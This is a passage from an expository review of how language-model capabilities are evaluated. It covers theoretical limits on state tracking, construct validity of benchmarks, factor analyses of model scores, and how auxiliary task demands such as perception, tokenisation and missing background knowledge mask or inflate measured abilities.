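where *xᵢ* is the input, *hᵢ* is the state, and *Aᵢ* and *Bᵢ* are tables of numbers (matrices). Merrill and colleagues proved that these models are in TC⁰ too. The formula can be unrolled into one large sum in which each input is multiplied by all the later *A*'s. If *A* is the same at every step, or has non-zero entries only on its diagonal, a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute the sum directly. S4 and Mamba satisfy one or other of these conditions, so the apparently sequential design gives them no advantage over transformers on this task.

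The team also trained networks on three tasks with 60 possible states each, so that differences would come from the kind of rule rather than the number of states. The hardest task used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The easiest was addition that wraps round at 60, like the minutes on a clock. Transformers and the state-space models S4 and Mamba did not learn the five-object task with a fixed number of layers. A recurrent neural network, an older design, learned it with one layer. The transformers and state-space models also did worse than the recurrent network on easier tasks, where no theorem predicted failure.

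A small change to the architecture removes the limit. When Merrill and colleagues let the whole matrix *A* depend on the input, a single layer learned the five-object task. Gated DeltaNet, a more recent design, multiplies its state by *I* − *βkkᵀ*, where *I* is the identity matrix and the network sets the number *β* and the direction *k* for each token. With *β* = 2 and *k* = (1, 0, −1, 0, 0)/√2, this multiplication swaps the first and third entries. If *β* can go up to 2, the design can express every state-tracking task with a finite number of states.

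### Written steps and extra layers

A transformer can also get past the limit by writing down the arrangement after every swap. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and one instruction, which a network of fixed depth can handle. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a number of written steps proportional to the input length is enough to track five objects, and to do any other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory. The theorem about single passes therefore doesn't apply to a reasoning model that writes out enough steps.

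However, recording five colours after each of 64,000 swaps makes the output at least 320,000 tokens long, even if every colour is a single token and the model writes nothing else.

Another way around the limit is to add layers, which can combine the swaps in pairs as the NC¹ circuit does. According to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026), which cites 2025 work by Merrill and Sabharwal, the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of swaps. If each round of pairing took two layers, a 64-layer network could do 32 rounds, enough for about four billion swaps. The impossibility proof is still correct, because that network would fail on some longer game, but it doesn't rule out success on the games anyone is likely to set.

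### What training finds

A proof that an architecture can express a solution means only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests this difference with StateBench, a set of tasks in which variables change their values. It has four levels:

| Level | Typical instruction | What happens to the value |
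|---|---|---|
| 1 | let x = 4 | Set once and never changed |
| 2 | x = 4, later x = 2 | Overwritten with a new value |
| 3 | x = x + 5 | Changed by an amount that depends on its old value |
| 4 | swap x and y | Exchanged with another variable's |

The fourth level is the ball game, with occasional resets to a new value. The team trained networks of 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on sequences of up to 64,000. On the first three levels, the transformers' accuracy fell on longer sequences. They did not fully learn the fourth level even at the lengths used in training. This failure does not follow from any theorem, since a large enough network can solve the task at any fixed length.

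Gated DeltaNet handled the first three levels perfectly at all lengths. On swaps, the version that can express a complete solution stayed accurate only up to about ten times its training length. It had apparently learned a method that fails on longer sequences instead of the general rule.

*The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports a similar gap for a looped transformer, which runs its input through the same layers repeatedly. With one pass per instruction, the network had enough depth to follow five objects. Its accuracy was 68.2% on sequences of length 40, which was within its training range, and 0% at length 1,000. Ordinary transformers with two and six layers reached at most 14.4% at length 40.

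Pretrained models did even worse on StateBench. Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and its hybrid version both scored at chance on swaps at every length, even though the hybrid's Gated DeltaNet layers can express the solution. The same sequences were much easier when worded in the style of an existing long-text test than when worded as changes to named spreadsheet cells.

The team also asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for the final state. All did well on the first two levels but fell to chance on the other two once the inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This does not confirm the circuit theorem, because these are reasoning models, which are not limited to a single pass, and they also failed on the third level, which an idealised transformer can solve at every length in a single pass. The models may have written too few steps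 or made an error in a long series of correct ones.

### Where the proofs mislead

The theorems concern idealised networks, and small details of the idealisation can change the conclusion. In 2025, Grazzi and colleagues proved that, if multiplication is exact, a family of recurrent networks cannot tell whether a light switch is on or off after many flips. This family includes the version of Gated DeltaNet with *β* no larger than 1. Yet that version learned the third level of StateBench, which includes tasks of this kind. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives a construction that solves the light-switch problem by using rounding. Every real computer rounds, so the proof does not bound the networks people actually run.

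Another weakness is that the basic theorem is about worst cases. It shows that a network cannot be right on every possible game, but the network could still get nearly all of them right. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) closes much of this gap for random games. Its proof disguises a game by inserting a random shuffle after each move and undoing it just before the next. Once merged with these shuffles, the moves look like completely random rearrangements, but anyone who knows the shuffles can recover the original result. If a constant-depth circuit did better than a certain ceiling on random games, it could be run on many disguised copies of any game, and combining the results would give the right answer. This is impossible if even TC⁰ circuits designed separately for each length cannot solve all of NC¹.

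Unlike random shuffles, most changes in a real document might just overwrite an old value, as on the second level of StateBench. To see how often harder tracking arises in practice, the StateBench paper counted the steps in short Python programs at which changing a variable could alter the final output. Many programs had very few such steps, but many others had a large number, so some ordinary code seems to need this harder tracking.

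The proofs also leave out tools, and a model could write a program to follow the swaps, as it could for the payroll. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that an outside program can help even when the model answers only small questions. The task is to decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of *N* points. An ordinary program keeps a list of the points reached so far and finds the answer by asking the model at most *N*² questions, each about whether one point links directly to another. A model with a limited chain of thought cannot do the whole search alone, unless TC⁰ contains a class of problems that most theorists believe it does not.

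## What capability a narrow task measures

The proofs about five balls concern an exactly defined task. Most testers want to conclude something about a vaguer ability, such as reasoning, and no theorem connects the two. Suppose a program generates number sequences such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ? and a model nearly always continues them correctly (here with 21, the sum of the two numbers before it). The tester concludes that the model can reason.

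Whether the score supports that conclusion is a question of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what its designers claim it measures. A construct is something, such as reasoning or extraversion, that researchers can't measure directly the way they measure height. Psychologists have long disagreed about what makes such a test valid, and Freiesleben compares three of their accounts to see which suits language models.

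### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, introduced the nomological network, a web of expected relations between constructs and observable things. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the web. For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows the web from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading theory of human abilities. This web has narrow tasks such as continuing sequences at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. The general factor explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

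On this account, the items in the sequence test should be a fair sample of sequences, which might include "Monday, Wednesday, Friday" as well as numbers. A second, independently built sequence test should give similar results. The tester then adds tests of other reasoning tasks, such as logical syllogisms and planning, and takes a weighted average of the scores. That average should correlate with scores for working memory, which the theory links to reasoning (convergent validity), but not with scores for emotional intelligence, which the theory treats as separate (discriminant validity).

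Some studies suggest that a model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. If so, either the tests or the theory relating the two abilities must be wrong, and the scores alone don't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed the inferential account, in which validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score. The four-premise payroll argument is an example. For the sequences, the tester would have to defend the inference from these items to sequences in general, then to reasoning, and then any decision that relies on the result. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using a test as part of its validity.

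The causal account is the most demanding. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A reasoning task would therefore be valid only if models really have a reasoning ability and stronger reasoners score higher because of it. One way to support this would be to find the mechanism responsible inside the network and show that changing it changes the answers.

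### Which account suits language models

Freiesleben argues that the causal account requires more than anyone can currently supply. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. The inferential account requires too little. Under it, researchers must defend the step from sequences to reasoning, but they get little help in working out what reasoning is. A nomological network gives "reasoning" a meaning without claiming anything about what exists inside the model.

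Networks have been more popular in theory than in practice. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists use them to quantify validity, and that as a result nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben expects this to be less of a problem for language models, since it is much easier to give fifty tests to one model than to one person.

The best reply from the causal side is that correlations are not enough, however large. Children with bigger feet have bigger vocabularies, but only because both grow with age. Freiesleben answers that a real causal structure would also produce correlations, so a good fit with the network is at least necessary. That's true, but a good fit doesn't help distinguish reasoning from a confounder such as model size. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden add, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, that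 statistical models of hidden abilities make consistent sense only if those abilities are real. If they are right, a researcher who uses such models to check a network has already assumed that the abilities are real, which the network was supposed to avoid.

A defender of the inferential account can point out that many decisions don't depend on whether a model can "reason". A company that wants a model to fill gaps in a table of regular payments needs evidence about how the model handles sequences and the company's own tables. Kane himself accepts that a claim about a theoretical construct typically needs a network, and he regards the accounts as complementary. This seems the most sensible position, because the claim that a model "can reason" needs a network to give it content, and the decision to rely on the model needs a separate argument.

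### Theories of human abilities

Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory describes people and may not describe language models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compare using human tests on models to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse. They distinguish two problems. The test's designers calibrated it on a human population, and the construct it measures in people may not apply to models.

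Researchers can test part of this through measurement invariance. A simple model of the score *X* on one item is

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*,

where *ξ* is the ability, *λ* is how strongly the item reflects it, *α* is the item's baseline and *ε* is noise. Invariance means that a person and a language model with the same *ξ* have the same distribution of scores. The sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 probably violates this, because it is the famous Fibonacci sequence and a language model will have met it many times in training. Its *α* would be higher for models than for most people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), which examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, also warns against assuming that a test validated on people is valid for models.

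Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, recounts how Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the benchmark scores of 591 models according to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. They could not get an acceptable fit, and ended up with one mixed factor for knowledge and reading and another that affected every benchmark. They may have assigned the benchmarks to the wrong abilities. Kearns concludes that researchers should build theories from language models' scores. Freiesleben would still start from the human theory and revise it, because readers will take "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the researchers intend.

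### Too little of the ability, or too much else

A test can fail to measure reasoning in two standard ways. One is construct underrepresentation, where part of the ability doesn't affect the score, so two models could differ in that part and still get the same result. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where the score depends partly on something other than reasoning and could therefore differ between models that reason equally well.

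The sequence test has a serious coverage problem, because number sequences test induction and some quantitative reasoning but hardly any deduction. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a division of human reasoning into these three parts, and notes that studies often overlook the division and use a single test of visual patterns. Scores on the sequence test can also vary somewhat for reasons unrelated to reasoning ability, since a model may recognise 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 as the prime numbers without working anything out.

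Removing irrelevant factors from a task tends to make it cover less of the capability being tested. To test the ability to find patterns, a tester might start with stories about a baker whose daily sales follow a pattern. Those also test reading, so the tester keeps only the numbers. But 1, 2, 4, ? could continue with 8 (doubling) or 7 (adding 1, then 2, then 3), so the score would depend on guessing which rule the tester had in mind. The tester therefore allows only sequences that rise by a fixed amount. This removes almost everything that could interfere with the score, but the task now tests subtraction and addition.

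A perfect test of one skill can be a worse measure of reasoning than a messy test of several. Suppose reasoning is the average of three skills that vary equally and independently across models. A perfect test of one skill has a correlation of √(1/3), or 0.58, with reasoning as a whole. A test that covers all three skills equally, but gets half of its variation from unrelated things such as reading, has a correlation of √(1/2), or 0.71. However, failures on the messy test are harder to explain.

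The result changes if the skills are correlated across models. If each pair has a correlation of *r*, the perfect narrow test has a correlation of √((1 + 2*r*)/3) with reasoning, which is higher than the messy test's correlation once *r* exceeds 0.25. How well a sequence test measures reasoning therefore depends on how strongly the skills are correlated, which researchers can estimate from scores.

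### Recovering capabilities from scores

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that would explain the correlations among many scores. Kearns applied it to 4,395 open models, which ranged from under 1 billion parameters to over 140 billion, and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language problems. The standard model is

*B* = *LF* + *E*.

Here *B* contains the scores, *F* each AI model's level on the hidden factors, *L* how strongly each task depends on each factor, and *E* whatever is specific to a single task. In Kearns's own version, the structured capabilities model, the factors depend on the logarithm of each AI model's size, and scores follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing and flattens out near 100%.

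The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. If the three reasoning skills were that closely related, a perfect narrow test would have a correlation of 0.87 with reasoning. But when Kearns controlled for model size, the average fell to 0.48, which would reduce the 0.87 to 0.81. So a narrow score predicts other abilities partly because it reflects the size of the model.

The standard analysis gave one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the shared variance and tracked model size. The structured model gave three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple tasks such as counting objects. The second involved logical deduction and detecting sarcasm. The third appeared mostly in the largest models and involved following several steps, including in a task about shuffled objects much like the ball game.

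Kearns describes the dominant factor as a stand-in for size that his model removes. However, a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size produced nearly the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to account for most of the result. All three factors in the structured model still correlate with size.

A better test is whether the factors predict scores on a task that the analysis has not used. Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn and compared his model with an existing method based on principal components, which doesn't allow for errors specific to one task. His model did better on 12 of the 19 and had a lower average error, 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one task. Kearns also makes no causal claim, and he interpreted the factors after seeing them. The factors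 are a plausible set of separate capabilities, but the thesis doesn't establish that the models have them.

Newer data point more towards a single factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks on a public leaderboard from July 2026, using the 96 model configurations with scores on all of them. The standard rule for choosing the number of factors kept one, and the models' scores on that factor closely followed their release dates. A transformation similar to Kearns's S-shaped curve made this factor more dominant, whereas in Kearns's data the curve had coincided with the split. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one factor, which explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

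*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts the general factor at 90% for five benchmarks and 19 models, but reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge. Zhu found that several factors predicted held-out scores slightly better than a single average did, explaining 81% of the variance compared with 77% on benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. The single average did better with a different family of prediction methods.

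When a general factor dominates, scores on the sequence test will probably correlate with scores on other tests of reasoning, as convergent validity requires. But if they correlate just as well with scores on tests of geography or sarcasm, the sequence test fails the discriminant check, and the tester has no evidence that it measures reasoning in particular. The score may mainly show that the model is large or recent.

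### A hard case: small invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns in text. They described rules for invented languages without giving examples, and chose rules whose correct output would look nothing like ordinary text. For every set of rules, they collected 50 outputs each from GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 with and without a chain of thought.

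One task asked for a story in a language made of rare letter pairs. In a control, the prompt listed the same pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. Rare pairs made up about 57% of GPT-4o's typical output in the original task and 0.2% in the control, so seeing the pairs in the prompt was not enough to make the model use them.

The translation tasks were much harder. In one, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the source language and the future tense in the target language, and the model must apply about 15 such rules together. Another has about 17 rules and replaces letters with digits and punctuation. On this second task, the median similarity to the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with a chain of thought, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.

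These models do well on standard benchmarks; OLMo 2, for example, scores 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that much of what people call reasoning requires the kind of abstraction their tasks do, so the gap between the models' scores on benchmarks and on these tasks more likely arises because at least some of the benchmarks lack construct validity. This suspicion is reasonable, since a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, which Zhu cites, found any evidence of construct validity for only about half.

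But the invented languages are open to the same criticism. Their unusual symbols split into many more tokens than English does, and the languages that split the most were roughly the hardest. In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor of a low score was that the correct output contained no normal English. Most models did worse on the story in rare letter pairs, which has one main rule, than on English sentences with extra verbs, which have two or three, although the tasks were scored differently. The 4,096-token limit presumably had to cover any chain of thought as well as the answer. When a model fails a task with 17 rules, the score doesn't show which rule it broke, or whether it understood them all but could not produce the answer.

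Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge much of this, saying that difficulty is inseparable from how they scored each task and that an imperfect answer doesn't mean the model failed to represent the rule. That caution fits their main argument, which relies on the models' successes. Strange symbols and a tight token limit would mostly lower scores, so they cannot easily explain why Qwen3 sometimes produced a perfect translation. But these factors matter a great deal to the argument against the benchmarks, which relies on failures. The benchmark results quoted for GPT-4o are actually from the earlier GPT-4, and the study includes none of the leading models of 2026.

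In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested translation to and from 21 existing constructed languages, including Esperanto. Models did better when the vocabulary came from natural languages, which is another reason to suspect that the choice of symbols affects scores. But familiar words may have helped partly because the models knew related languages, not only because of the words' form. To separate the effect of the symbols from that of the rules, a tester could run the translation task twice with identical rules, once with rare letter pairs and once with ordinary English syllables. If scores rose sharply in the second version, most of the gap that Zimmerman and colleagues attribute to the benchmarks would come from their own choice of symbols.

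## Failing a task despite having the capability

A test's auxiliary demands are the things it requires besides the skill under study. They can include working with unfamiliar symbols, reading an image or writing a very long answer, and any of these can make a model fail even though it has the skill.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what speakers know about their language, from performance, which is what they do with it on a particular occasion. Most English speakers easily follow "The mouse that the cat caught escaped" but get lost in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped". The second sentence only uses the same rule twice, so they probably run out of working memory. Firestone points out that English speakers who don't understand Mandarin, by contrast, lack the knowledge itself.

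Child psychologists met the same problem with hidden objects. Jean Piaget noticed that infants younger than about eight months don't search for a toy once someone covers it with a cloth, and he concluded that they don't yet understand that hidden objects still exist. But searching also requires an infant to plan and carry out two movements, pulling the cloth away and then grasping the toy. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon and colleagues removed that demand by measuring only how long infants looked. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing backwards towards a hidden box. They looked longer when the screen went all the way down, as if the box had vanished, than when it stopped at the box. Some psychologists reply that the infants may have looked longer simply because they preferred the larger movement.

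Researchers have made similar mistakes about animals. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a test in which an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container out of sight, leaves the reward there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the reward, and early studies concluded that they can't track hidden objects. Later work found that the container distracts them, and several other tests suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

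### Conditions for a fair comparison

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between humans and machines fairer, mostly using networks that classify images.

One way to compare machines with people more fairly is to give the machines human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make a network label a picture of a cat as a dog. Part of this apparent difference in how networks and people process images comes from the eye. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still work if the network received the picture through a model of the human retina. The changes they found made the cat look more like a dog to people too, at least at a brief glance.

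Another way to compare people and machines is to give people the machine's limits. Some networks label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same labels, people picked the network's label more often than chance would predict.

Sometimes the fairest way to compare people and neural networks is to test them on different materials. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a certain size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, but researchers had selected those patches by testing people. With patches selected by testing networks instead, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

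Some failures remain after such checks. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all performed at or near chance. The task had only two possible answers, and ducklings and insects can do similar tasks. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone concluded that these feedforward networks, designed before 2020, really differed from people in this respect.

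### Probabilities and explicit questions

Testers can remove the demand of answering a question by measuring a language model's probabilities directly. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. A tester can therefore check whether the model gives grammatical sentences higher probabilities than ungrammatical ones.

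Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared two ways of testing a model on pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the first, the model succeeded if it gave the correct sentence the higher probability. In the second, they asked the model in a prompt which sentence was more grammatical and told it to answer 1 or 2. They made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model choose between given answers with having it write its own.

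They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The more demanding method generally gave lower scores, and the gap was larger in smaller models. This link with size was statistically significant in three of the four areas. The exception was a set of trick problems, on which larger models strongly favoured the intuitive wrong answers. For example, if a coat and a chair cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first.

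Hu and Frank's explanation is that training teaches a model to predict text, whereas an explicit question also requires it to interpret the instruction and match the better sentence to a number. Larger models are more likely to manage these extra steps. The same pattern appeared during the training of a single 7-billion-parameter model, whose abilities were detectable earlier with the easier method.

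In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) measured this gap in newer models, using 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages that test whether verbs and participles agree with their subjects. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) scored 47 percentage points higher when tested by probabilities than by explicit questions. For the largest (27 billion), the gap was 7 points. These were base models. After post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, the gaps narrowed to 23 and 4 points.

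In large models the gap can reverse, with explicit questions giving higher scores than sentence probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models and found this reversal in those with at least 70 billion parameters. The largest post-trained Gemma 4 model that Chen and Jumelet tested also scored higher on questions (82%) than by probabilities (76%). Its base version had scored 84% on questions and 86% by probabilities, so the reversal came from a fall in the probability score, not from better answers to questions. A sentence's probability is therefore not a pure measure of grammatical knowledge either.

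Song and colleagues also found that the two methods often disagreed about which pairs a model got right. Agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If explicit questions tested the same knowledge and just added a task demand, one would expect closer agreement, at least in the large models that handle such questions well. The two methods may partly measure different things.

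Larger models can also struggle with tasks that smaller ones handle. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary prompts hid large models' ability on 7.7% of benchmark problems, and that asking for short answers put them ahead of smaller models.

### Reading the picture or finding the rule

ARC puzzles are supposed to test reasoning, but a model that receives them as images must first work out what the images contain. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate perception from reasoning. In the first stage of their pipeline, a prompt directs a model to describe each image in words, focusing on features people notice easily, such as objects, colours and shapes. The model receives one image at a time, so it can't compare an input with its output and include the rule in the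 description. In the second stage, a model tries to solve the puzzle using all the descriptions and the original images.

The team used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colours. Bongard-LOGO shows two groups of drawings, only one of which shares some concept, and asks which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, six scenes show which objects make a board light up, and the model must say whether a new set of objects would light it, would not, or could do either. The same model did both stages here:

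| Puzzles | Model | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

In a further test on ACRE, the stronger GPT-4o wrote the descriptions and the weaker LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning. This combination scored 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o alone. Better descriptions closed about 85% of the original gap between the two models.

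Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. They attribute about 80% of failures to perception. Their counts for the runs without descriptions give a slightly higher share, 103 of 120 (about 86%).

The models would not necessarily have solved 80% of the failed puzzles if they had read the pictures correctly, because a model that misread a picture might have made a reasoning error even with a correct reading. When each model wrote its own descriptions, perception errors fell by 41 across the three samples, but reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34, so total failures fell by only 24.

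Writing a description might also involve part of the reasoning. Suppose a grid contains a green shape and, in the corner, a small block whose one yellow square shows how far to turn the shape. A description that mentions "a green shape, and a separate block with one yellow square" already divides the grid into the parts that matter. Chollet deliberately designed ARC to assume the notion of an object, so finding the objects is arguably part of the test. In Bongard-LOGO, a good description of one drawing could even name the shared concept.

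Describing images separately rules out comparisons between them, but it doesn't prevent this kind of help. The objection applies less to ACRE, because a model given a list of the objects in each scene must still work out which ones light the board. Extra text might also help by giving the model more intermediate steps. One check would be to have a fixed program list the coloured squares without grouping them, then compare the model's performance on those lists with its performance on ordinary descriptions.

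The study gives good evidence that perception limited these two models, which date from 2023 and 2024. It gives little evidence about current models, or about tests that present ARC grids as rows of numbers. Work on ConceptARC, a related set of tasks, has found that correct answers can mislead too.

### Counting letters

Language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that a model receives tokens, not letters. If "strawberry" is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", the input doesn't directly show that the last token contains two r's.

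The task is still possible despite the split. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens, here 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Since a model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, it could in principle store the letter counts for each token and add them up.

Splitting words into tokens does not seem to be the main cause of letter-counting errors, since words with more tokens are barely harder. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on words of 4 to 10 letters and found an average correlation of only −0.05 between the number of tokens and a correct count. The correlations were stronger for word length (−0.21) and the true number of occurrences (−0.31). Tokens had a clearer effect when models had to locate a letter in a word. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of errors on that task was the length of the token containing the letter.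 *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that models counted random strings in a list more accurately than items that used about a quarter as many tokens, though random strings may also be easier to tell apart.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which had to give the count immediately. Most did little better than the 33% expected from guessing, and one almost always answered 1. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even for words it had not seen in training. The last layers then tended to lower the probability of the correct answer.

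So the information was present, but that may not amount to a capability. The classifier learned from many labelled examples how to extract the count, which the model itself didn't use. By Harding and Sharadin's definition, the model can count letters only if it does so reliably under some set of conditions. Asking a model to spell the word out first, or to run a short program, often helps.

Leading models now answer the strawberry question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives examples from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes on variants, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r. It also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the original question. The examples were few and chosen to trip the models up, so they don't show how common such errors were in those versions, which newer models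 have since replaced.

Some arithmetic errors come from how numbers are split into tokens, not from a lack of ability. A model may receive 1234567 as 123, 456 and 7, which doesn't line up with thousands and millions. Voudouris and colleagues cite work in which grouping the digits from the right, as 1, 234 and 567, greatly improved results. The problems were the same, so the original grouping must have caused many of the failures.

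### Missing background knowledge

Testers often invent names and facts so that a model can't answer from memory. But a model that fails such a test may be bad at reasoning, or it may lack background knowledge that it would normally use.

*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat et al., 2025) addresses this by building two versions of the same world, with over 6,000 linked pages generated from 161,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database. One version uses real names. The other replaces them with invented ones, so Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Vancouver becomes Metronis, which is still named after a person called Metronis. General knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors, is useful in both. Since the pages and links are otherwise identical, the difference in a model's scores measures how much it benefits from knowing the real facts.

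One task had 1,200 questions that each combine several facts, such as who gave their name to the city where a certain actor was born. Without access to the pages, the six models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions about the real world and almost zero on questions about the invented one. This gap widened slightly when the models could search the pages once, and narrowed for most of them when they could alternate between searching and reasoning. When Gu and colleagues supplied all the necessary pages among some irrelevant ones, the gap disappeared or reversed. The models therefore failed in the invented world largely because they didn't find the right pages, as the search software worked less well with unfamiliar names.

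The other task was to get from one page to another by following links. With only the links visible, success rates were 20 to 30 percentage points higher in the real world. Showing the full text of each page narrowed the gap by 9 points for GPT-5-mini and 7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but did not close it. Someone who knows that Ghent is in Belgium can make a good guess at which link leads towards Brussels, even if no page has said where Ghent is.

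Which of the two navigation scores is misleading depends on the target capability. The invented-world score understates how well models find things on the ordinary web, while the real-name score overstates how well they navigate a company's internal documents, which no model has seen before.

### Making the excuse testable

One objection is that a model's defender can blame any failure on an auxiliary demand and, if removing that demand doesn't help, suggest another. The claim that the model has the capability then can't be tested, and a tester could use the same reasoning to credit a system with a capability it lacks.

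Suppose someone claims that a model has a skill but failed a task because of some other demand. The claim is testable if they name the demand in advance, remove it while still testing the skill, and predict how much the score will rise. If the score doesn't rise as predicted, that counts against the claim. The tester should also give the changed task to a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the change probably gives away part of the answer.

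Wang and colleagues' counts allow a rough check of this sort, although nobody made the prediction in advance. Without descriptions, GPT-4o apparently read 11 of 50 sampled Mini-ARC puzzles correctly and solved 6 of them. With descriptions, it read 26 correctly and solved 13, close to the 14 or so expected if only perception had changed. This supports the claim that misreading caused many of the failures, but also suggests that even with perfect perception, GPT-4o would have solved only about half of the puzzles.

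On ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 apparently read 18 of 50 puzzles correctly on its own and solved 12. GPT-4o's descriptions eliminated the perception errors. At the same rate of 12 solved for every 18 read correctly, LLaVA-1.5 would then have solved about 33 puzzles, but it solved 41. The difference could be chance, since a rate based on 18 puzzles is very uncertain, or the descriptions could have included some of the reasoning.

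Sometimes removing a demand reveals little hidden ability. In the 36 languages with the least web text, Chen and Jumelet's post-trained models averaged only 63% when scored by probabilities, where guessing gives 50%. Adding a short introduction in the language helped somewhat, so the models knew a little more than the first measurement showed. But unless someone identifies another demand whose removal produces a larger gain, the best explanation is that the models know little of the grammar.

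Even strong evidence that a model failed a task despite having the capability may not matter to someone deciding whether to use it. If a company's payroll records are scanned images, a model that misreads them will get the payroll wrong, however good its arithmetic is.

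## Passing a task without the capability

A horse called Clever Hans became famous in Germany in 1904 because he seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and name the composer of a piece of music. He answered by tapping a hoof. Some people suspected that his trainer was giving him the answers, but Hans could still perform when the trainer was away. A board that studied him that year concluded that his abilities were genuine.

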